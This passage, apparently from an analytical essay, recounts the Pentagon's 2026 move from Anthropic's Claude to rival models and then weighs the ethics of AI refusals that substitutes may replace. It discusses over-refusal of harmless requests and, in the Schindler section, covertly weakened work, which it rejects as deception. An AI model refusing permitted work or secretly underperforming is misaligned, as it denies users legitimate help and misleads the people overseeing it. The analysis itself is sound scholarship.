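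*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) gives the latest detailed account of the outcome. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, had switched "months ago".

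| Who and when | What was to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Defense One's sources, late February | A comparably powerful model on classified networks | 3 months or more |
| Defense One's sources, late February | Full replacement of the capability | 12 months or more |
| Pentagon order, 5 March | Removal of all Anthropic products | 180 days |
| Saunders, March | Certification of a replacement system | 12 to 18 months |
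| Michael, 10 September | About 90% of the move complete | Just over 6 months |

If Michael is right, the longest forecasts were too pessimistic for most of the work. But he had led the negotiations and written the memo that justified excluding Anthropic, so he had an interest in reporting a smooth change. He also did not say what the 90% was a share of, so 90% of users could have moved while the most complicated systems still ran on Claude.

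The three-month forecast was probably too optimistic for the military as a whole. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Maven may have switched around then or soon afterwards, if Michael meant at least two months by "months ago".

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadline. Counted from 5 March, the 180 days ended on 1 September, nine days before Michael said that a tenth of the move remained. However, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), from the Taiwanese site TechNews, reported that the Air Force's research laboratory had told contractors to finish by 1 September, which it described as earlier than the Pentagon's deadline. The Pentagon may therefore have been counting from a later date.

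### What slowed the change

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that replacing the model itself takes minutes, and quoted a source close to Palantir who said it was "simple to swap out the models". Most of the delay came from the approvals, software and habits that had developed around Claude.

Any replacement needed security approval before it could run on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". In February, Claude was the only frontier model on those networks, partly because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest share of the military's cloud computing. The Pentagon had signed $200 million contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, but those contracts didn't make the companies'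 models available for classified work.

Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, a source told Reuters. The platform used prompts and workflows that programmers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Defense One's sources said operators would have to rearrange the data they fed into the models, check that the replacements worked as expected, and re-examine how they shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely.

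Users then had to learn how the new model fails. People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts worked badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users, who had built the most customised workflows, would be the most exposed.

Some users preferred Claude and delayed replacing it. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that Anthropic and the government would settle. That hope was reasonable. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here."

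Contractors likewise had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and withdrawing from Claude in a way that would let them return. Some of the delay therefore reflects people waiting for Claude to come back, much as users wait during an outage, so the technical work itself required less than the six months.

### What sped it up

Rival suppliers wanted the work. OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems within hours of Trump's order, and Google and xAI already had Pentagon contracts. On 12 March Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said its products were still integrated with Anthropic but would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using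 Claude AI LLMs*.

Customers that already used several models had little to change. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

The way the military used Claude probably also made it easier to replace. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software, turned large amounts of information into readable summaries, and had no connection to weapons. Several models can write a good summary, but models differ more on long tasks with many dependent steps. Programmers who had built their own agents with Claude had more to lose from switching.

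Staff also had strong reasons to obey. One official who considered the change wasteful told Reuters that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Few private companies could put that much pressure on employees to give up a tool they liked.

Anthropic's cooperation mattered too. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth assumed in his order that Anthropic would keep providing Claude for up to six months. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model on 27 February, the military would have had no frontier model on its classified networks. Based on estimates from Defense One's sources, that gap could have lasted three months or more.

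### Complaints about quality

All the public evidence on how well the substitutes worked is anecdotal. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Excel. Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code and the agents they had built, though another senior official said they shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

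Six months later Michael gave the opposite impression. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Michael has an interest in the outcome, and his comparison of the companies may also be unfair. A model installed on a military network does not change until someone replaces it. If the Pentagon stopped installing new Claude models in March, as seems likely, users were comparing a recent ChatGPT with an old Claude.

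In the most striking complaint Vincent reported, an official who pays for Claude at home said that work that took 20 minutes there took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government's platform, which could not build agents or connect to an email inbox. Claude might have been nearly as slow with the same restrictions, so the comparison is weak evidence of the models' relative quality.

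None of these accounts gives a usable value for *q*, the relative quality in the replacement formula. They suggest that quality was worst early in the change, when some people had only a spreadsheet to replace Claude. An average taken in September would miss that period.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that officials had kept negotiating with a company they called a threat, and were still discussing work with it on its new Mythos model.

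On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The case concerned the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority considered it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down and make a military operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

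On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

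A court victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to take Claude back. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. Overturning the designation would mainly help Anthropic with defence contractors and other customers deterred by the label. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

### A migration instead of a detour

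The Pentagon could have used another company's model for only the two prohibited uses. Suppose these would have made up 1% of the military's AI work (an invented figure). The Pentagon chose to move the other 99% as well, so nearly all the cost and delay came from replacing Claude in work that Anthropic was willing to do.

The case is therefore good evidence of how long a large, security-conscious organisation takes to leave its main supplier, but poor evidence of how long it would take to replace the model for a single refused task. Another model would still have needed security approval to do that one task, but Maven's workflows could have stayed as they were, and most users would have had nothing to relearn.

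The government's break with Anthropic was also incomplete. The California judge cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos in April. Anthropic was offering the model for defensive cybersecurity work. The government gave the court no explanation. I think officials may have been willing to replace Claude for summarising intelligence but not to give up a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws.

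The change also made the Pentagon less vulnerable to future refusals. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the Pentagon now wants several. If one supplier refuses a task, the military can give it to another that will accept it, without repeating the whole approval process. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, so the new suppliers may face pressure from their own staff to set limits.

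### What happened to the refused uses

Replacing the supplier doesn't show that the military went ahead with what Anthropic had refused. None of the court rulings or news reports describes a new supplier's model conducting mass surveillance of Americans or controlling a fully autonomous weapon. The military could easily keep such uses secret, but the Pentagon says it never wanted them. If that is true, there was no refused output to replace, so the replacement share doesn't apply to this refusal. Anthropic's ban might still have prevented something a later administration would want.

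If the Pentagon does want these uses, the terms of its contracts with Claude's replacements matter. OpenAI said that it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's, but it later had to amend its agreement, according to O'Brien and Toropin. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Scientific American describes the first version as accepting the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, and reports that OpenAI added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. Amodei, who had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal note, for which he later apologised.

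Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, which suggests that Google and xAI accepted "any lawful use". His remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns also suggests they did. But neither confirms what their contracts say, and OpenAI's amendment shows that the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits from a supplier it wanted.

How fully ChatGPT can replace Claude for surveillance depends largely on whether OpenAI's limits go further than the law. If they forbid only what is already illegal, ChatGPT could do the legal but unprecedented monitoring that worried Anthropic, and the Pentagon could replace Claude completely. If they match Anthropic's ban, the Pentagon gained nothing on surveillance by moving to OpenAI and would have to ask Google or xAI instead.

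## Is a refusal worth making if it is partly replaced?

When Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, OpenAI, Google and xAI already had Pentagon contracts. Someone who thinks refusing is pointless when others will do the work would say that Anthropic lost its customer for nothing. That argument has three premises:

1. If a model refuses a task, the user will find a substitute.
2. The substitute's work will be as good and will arrive as soon.
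3. A refusal is worth making only if it leads to a better outcome.

If all three claims are true, no refusal is worth making. The first two are factual, and the third is a moral claim that philosophers were debating long before frontier models existed.

### Will somebody else do it?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in the title of his 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his main examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. A hired killer could say the same, so most of us are reluctant to take the excuse seriously. Yet Glover thinks it is very hard for a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, to refute.

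MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies the same reasoning to good deeds. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week, and the person who would otherwise have had her job would have saved nine, then her taking the job saves one extra life a week. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had promoted this idea, later played it down in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It warned that people need a much more detailed analysis before concluding from replaceability that they will have little impact.

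A refused request also differs from a job vacancy in who has to search for a replacement. When a weapons laboratory advertises a post, several chemists apply, and the post stays open until one of them fills it. When a model refuses a request from the housing office, a clerk has to think of another model, open it and explain the job. During the Meta outage, people who had never used a rival messaging service hardly switched at all, which suggests that many people don't bother. Automatic fallback is much closer to the laboratory's vacancy, because the developer has already chosen the model that takes over.

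Users can therefore make the premise true by their own choices. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes a similar case, in which factory farmers add so much waste to their supply chains that no single purchase affects how many animals they raise. If only effects matter, each purchase would then be harmless, even though the farmers had caused even more suffering. Similarly, a customer who sets up fallback to a permissive model makes the strict model's refusals pointless. It would be strange if that alone gave the strict model's developer a good reason to comply.

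### A worse substitute can do more harm

The replacement formula counts a low-quality substitute as an incomplete replacement, but a worse repair list can do more harm. Suppose the first model refuses to send out a repair list that no one has reviewed, and a more permissive model sends one instead. If the first model would have put every gas leak at the top and the second misses some, tenants are worse off than if the first model had not refused.

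MacAskill retells a well-known case of this kind invented by Bernard Williams, another British philosopher. George opposes chemical weapons, but a factory that makes them offers him a job. If he declines, the factory will hire someone far more zealous, so his refusal would speed up production. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. He deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

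A model could copy Schindler's inefficiency only by deceiving its user. Anthropic's constitution (Askell et al.) forbids this, including handing over deliberately weakened work while pretending otherwise. Glover suggests a reason for such a rule. He imagines the scientist taking the weapons job and working as slowly as he can without being fired, and warns that someone who lies constantly in one part of life may find it hard to stay honest in the rest.

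A model can openly do the job more carefully, though. It could rank the repairs, mark the doubtful cases and urge the office to check them. That may protect tenants better than an outright refusal that sends the office to a less careful model.

### Harms too small to notice

Even if the office has no substitute, so that the refusal stops one unreviewed list from going out, the effect on how the country is governed is tiny.

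Glover uses a story about beans to answer the claim that tiny harms don't count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so if unnoticeable harms count as zero, none of the bandits has harmed anyone, even though all the bowls are empty. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one lunch, just as in the first raid. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

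By this principle, if the unreviewed lists of 1,000 offices together do visible harm, each office accounts for a thousandth of it. In the housing example, 45 of every 100 refused requests still ended in an unreviewed list, so refusing one office still prevents, on average, 0.55 of a thousandth of the harm instead of a full thousandth.

However, Glover is inclined to say that small effects do no harm if they never add up to anything that anyone could notice. If only three offices in the country ever wanted unreviewed lists, refusing them would do nothing to keep humans in control of government, though it might still protect their tenants.

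Glover's essay inspired Derek Parfit's thinking on this question, and Parfit also argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted this conclusion but called Parfit's three main arguments for it highly questionable.

### When either of two models would do the job

The principle of divisibility doesn't support refusing if the refusal changes nothing, as when two models would both send the list and the office can use either.

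Parfit discusses a case with the same structure. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman changes whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Petersson (2004) says in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's case for looking beyond a single act's effects rests mainly on intuitions about examples like this.

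By this reasoning, the two models' developers together harm the tenants if the lists are harmful. But that doesn't settle what either developer should do if the other won't change. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) raises this problem for any theory of group duties. It isn't clear whether an individual member inherits the group's duty, or what that member should do when it conflicts with their own duty.

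Dividing the responsibility equally can also give the wrong answer. Kagan borrows an example from Parfit in which five people save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. Each person's share is five lives, but the fifth rescuer could have saved somebody else instead, and all 25 would still have lived. Likewise, if four companies' refusals already block a task, a fifth company's refusal blocks nothing more, however we divide the credit. The bandits are different because each of them does take 100 beans.

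### Thresholds and buffers

Some harms happen in jumps. Kagan gives the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens that farms raise and kill. But a shopper who doesn't know how many others are buying has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference, and the difference is 25 chickens:

expected effect = 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

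The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore the same as if the butcher ordered a new one after every sale.

Housing offices could work similarly. Suppose a region cuts one reviewer's job for every 25 offices that stop reviewing their lists. Each office that stops has a 1 in 25 chance of causing a job cut, or an expected loss of 0.04 jobs. If a refusal prevents an unreviewed list 55% of the time, it saves 0.022 jobs on average.

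Kagan accepts that the reasoning fails when the shopper knows how many other people will buy. If you are certain that exactly 66 others will buy a chicken today, yours will be the 67th and won't trigger an order, so a consequentialist has no objection to your buying it, apart from side effects such as encouraging others. A refusal fits this exception best when the developer knows that the customer's fallback model will accept the task and do it equally well.

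Budolfson thinks that we are often close to this position even without exact numbers. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Sales never come near that threshold because the unsold shirts act as a buffer, so buying one shirt has almost no chance of causing him to print more. Budolfson argues that meat supply chains contain buffers too, since shops and wholesalers always have some unsold meat. On his view, the expected effect of one purchase is much closer to zero than to the average effect of all purchases.

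The region might cut reviewers' jobs only when at least half of its offices stop reviewing. If only a tenth ever want to stop, one more unreviewed list has essentially no effect on jobs.

Budolfson criticises Alastair Norcross's argument about chickens along with Kagan's. Norcross replies that quite different estimates of the expected effect could justify the same behaviour. For example, a refusal that saves 0.002 jobs on average instead of 0.022 may still be worth making if the office loses almost nothing from it.

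Budolfson's objection is strongest where we know how the buffers work. He can explain in detail how American ranchers decide how many cattle to raise, but nobody knows in comparable detail how many decisions a government can hand to machines before its officials lose control. Kagan's assumption that we don't know how close the threshold is therefore seems more reasonable for governments than for supply chains. But this ignorance also means we can't be sure the threshold exists.

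Small chances matter most when the stakes are very high. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, considers an American presidential election in which one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. There were about 230 million Americans at the time, so the expected total benefit of voting for the better candidate was more than twice the average American's gain from that candidate's victory, before subtracting the burden of voting. For the same reason, a refusal that has only a small chance of preventing a mass-casualty attack can be worthwhile, but the stakes of one unreviewed list of boiler repairs are not comparable.

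### One refusal or one rule?

The effect of a refusal has to be calculated differently from the effect of a shopper's decision about one chicken, because a developer who trains a model to refuse unreviewed repair lists decides for every office that asks.

Suppose 10,000 offices use the same model, and the government will abolish reviewers' jobs if at least 6,000 of them stop reviewing. If the model complies, all 10,000 stop. If it refuses only one office, 9,999 still stop and the jobs disappear. If it refuses them all and 45% send unreviewed lists anyway, only 4,500 stop and the jobs survive. Refusing every office can therefore change the outcome even when the refusal is partly replaced and refusing a single office would have made no difference.

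A rule's effect can be very different from the fraction of requests it stops. In the same example, with a replacement share of 45%, the rule saves all the jobs. If the share were 70%, 7,000 offices would stop reviewing and the rule would save no jobs, although it still stopped 3,000 lists.

Judging the rule by its results doesn't require an unusual moral theory, because training a model is itself an act with very large effects. A developer therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute over rule consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Kagan sets that view aside because it can condemn an act that does no harm. Kagan's doubts about group duties also matter less here, because a single company controls all 10,000 answers.

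The dispute returns when the model has good evidence that refusing a particular request will change nothing. MacIntosh (2022), in *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, draws on the philosopher David Gauthier to argue that companies should follow the policy that is most advantageous to adopt, even when breaking it would be more advantageous at the time. He writes about business conduct such as bribery and judges policies by the company's own advantage, but the reasoning also suits a model that answers millions of people.

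Sticking to the rule is also practical, because if a model complied whenever users could get the work done elsewhere, they would soon learn to say that they could, and the model couldn't check. An exception for already freely available information is safer because the developer can confirm that the information is available before writing the exception.

### "Many hands"

Anthropic's constitution gives a related reason for refusing to help people seize power illegitimately. It observes that in the past, such attempts needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and failed when enough of them refused. AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. The constitution therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts need, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from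 Anthropic.

The obvious objection to refusing is that willing substitutes will do the work. Suppose a plot depends on 1,000 officials and 100 of them refuse. The plotters have to find 100 replacements, and anyone they approach might expose them. If AI does all 1,000 jobs and the model refuses, the plotters need only one other model, which they can run 1,000 times. Finding one may not be hard, since the most permissive model in PowerBench accepted nearly all of the requests for help with gaining power at others' expense, though these requests were fairly mild.

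One company can't provide this check alone, but plotters may not be able to switch models quickly and quietly. Even with the president's backing and Anthropic's cooperation, the Pentagon took more than six months to move most of its work away from Claude, and the move was public. Plotters who rely on surprise may not have that long. A model that refuses would also stop all 1,000 jobs at once, whereas colleagues can often cover for a few officials who refuse.

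A careful plotter would test models in advance and install one that complies. Refusal is therefore most useful against people acting in a hurry, and in institutions where changing models requires approval from someone outside the plot. It also becomes more effective as more developers adopt it, because plotters then have fewer models to choose from.

The passage doesn't apply to the housing office, because the office isn't plotting anything. But the gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without anyone planning it.

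### How refusing can do harm

So far, the worst outcome considered has been that a refusal changes nothing. But refusals also have downsides, which makes the case against them stronger.

The most obvious harm of refusing is the loss of useful work when a model mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one. A nurse who asks which dose of a drug would be fatal may be trying to prevent an accident. Some of the harmless protein research that Claude Opus 4.7 refused to help with could lead to medicines. Askell and colleagues accept that such refusals do real damage and warn against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

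Refusals may also stop the wrong people. If people planning harm try harder than the merely curious to find another source, substitutes replace more of the harmful output than of the useful output.

Finally, users who move to a less careful model send it their other requests too. Someone who leaves because a model wouldn't discuss drug doses may later ask the new model about chest pain, or about a plan to confront a former partner. The old model might have urged them to call an ambulance or talked them out of the plan. Their old provider also loses the chance to notice if they start to misuse AI.

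An invented example combines these effects. A model with 10,000 users refuses 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests a year. Each harmful task would do 10 units of harm, and each harmless one would do 1 unit of good. Substitutes replace 60% of both kinds. Fifty users switch to a less careful model, whose answers to their other requests cause 2 extra units of harm per user.

| Effect of refusing | Calculation | Units |
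|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 100 × 0.4 × 10 | +400 |
| Useful work lost | 900 × 0.4 × 1 | −360 |
| Extra harm from users who leave | 50 × 2 | −100 |
| Net effect | | −60 |

If nobody left, the refusals would do slightly more good than harm, with a net effect of +40. Just 20 departures, or one user in 500, would cancel that. If people with harmful requests try harder and replace 80% of what the model refused them, the harm prevented falls to 200 units and the net effect to −260.

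If substitutes replaced everything, the first two rows would be zero and the net effect would be −100. Refusing would then be worse than changing nothing, because its only remaining effect would be the harm from driving users away.

### Keeping the benefits and reducing the costs

Most of the losses in this example come from refusing harmless requests, so a developer can reduce them without giving up refusals. Suppose the model gives the 900 harmless users partial answers that contain 80% of what they wanted. The useful work lost falls from 360 units to 72, and the net effect rises from −60 to +228, even if the same 50 users leave, though fewer probably would. This works only if the partial answers give the other 100 users nothing they can use for harm.

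The severity of the harm matters even more. If each harmful task did 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, refusing would prevent 40,000 units, and the other two rows would hardly matter. So refusing to help with weapons can be right despite many mistakes, while a rule about repair lists must be fairly accurate to be worthwhile.

The number of users who leave is uncertain but probably small, except among specialists whose ordinary work looks dangerous. Companies should also be suspicious of the argument that refusing sends users to less careful rivals when that argument favours them. Any company can believe that its own model is the careful one and persuade itself that accepting a profitable but doubtful job protects the public.

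If several companies reason like this, standards can fall step by step in what Glover calls a spiral. A small party that wins few votes looks hopeless and then wins even fewer, so a vote for it can matter even when it can't win. Similarly, each AI company that starts to accept a task makes the remaining refusals less effective and more expensive, which gives the next company a reason to follow.

A refusal can also put pressure on other companies to raise their standards, even if the customer finds a substitute immediately. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI's staff and the public might have objected less to OpenAI's first Pentagon agreement, or never heard about the issue.

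Another side effect Glover mentions is that scientists who work on chemical weapons will look like hypocrites if they campaign against them. A company that sells a service will have similar trouble persuading a government to ban it.

He also considers whether it is unfair to leave the effort to others. If one person stops pushing a stalled car, the rest have to push harder, but my staying at home doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. He accepts that fairness gives a reason to help push the car but not to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, adds that a defender of fairness would consider free-riding wrong even if it burdened nobody. Refusing a popular task is more like pushing the car, since a company that stops refusing can take customers from those that still refuse.

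These side effects won't always be large enough to matter. Glover admits that a little-known scientist with a large family to support and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job. A small developer whose refusals nobody hears about is in a similar position.

### Refusing to take part

Some reasons for refusing don't depend on the outcome. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that lies might come to rule the world, but not with his help. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle and criticizes it because keeping our own hands clean may harm other people. He recalls Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold too, she kicks them off and shouts that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

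Williams tested the principle with a harder case. A traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but denied that counting lives was enough to settle the question, because what a person does personally also matters.

MacAskill argues that such reasons are much weaker when taking part leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise be. He suggests asking the people affected. If the only alternative to a careful model is a careless one, well-informed tenants might well ask the careful model to send the list. But the office could also accept the careful model's offer to draft a list for a person to approve, and many tenants would presumably prefer that to an unreviewed list from either model.

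Even MacAskill doesn't defend becoming a hired killer to give the money away. Some acts wrong a particular person regardless of who else is willing to do them. Budolfson makes the same point about joining a group assault, which would violate the victim's rights even if the others would have inflicted the same injuries anyway.

This matters more for AI models than for shoppers, because a model often does the objectionable act itself. If a government uses a model to read a million people's private messages, those people have a complaint against whoever supplied it for that purpose, even if a rival would have supplied another. Their complaint is weaker if the model only helped write a general-purpose database that the government later misused.

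Williams would add that acting against one's deepest commitments damages one's integrity. Whether a model has commitments of its own is an open question, but the people who run a company do. Amodei kept his company out of the uses he objected to by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and he offered to help the military move to another supplier, much as the Solzhenitsyn principle recommends.

MacAskill replies that integrity does not require people to keep a commitment that rests on a mistake. If a company refuses to send unreviewed repair lists only because it wants to protect tenants, and then learns that its refusals drive offices to a model that overlooks gas leaks, it should change the rule. If it refuses because it believes that people should make public decisions about other people's homes, the discovery doesn't show that this belief is mistaken, but the company would still have to consider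 whether its principle is worth the risk to the tenants.
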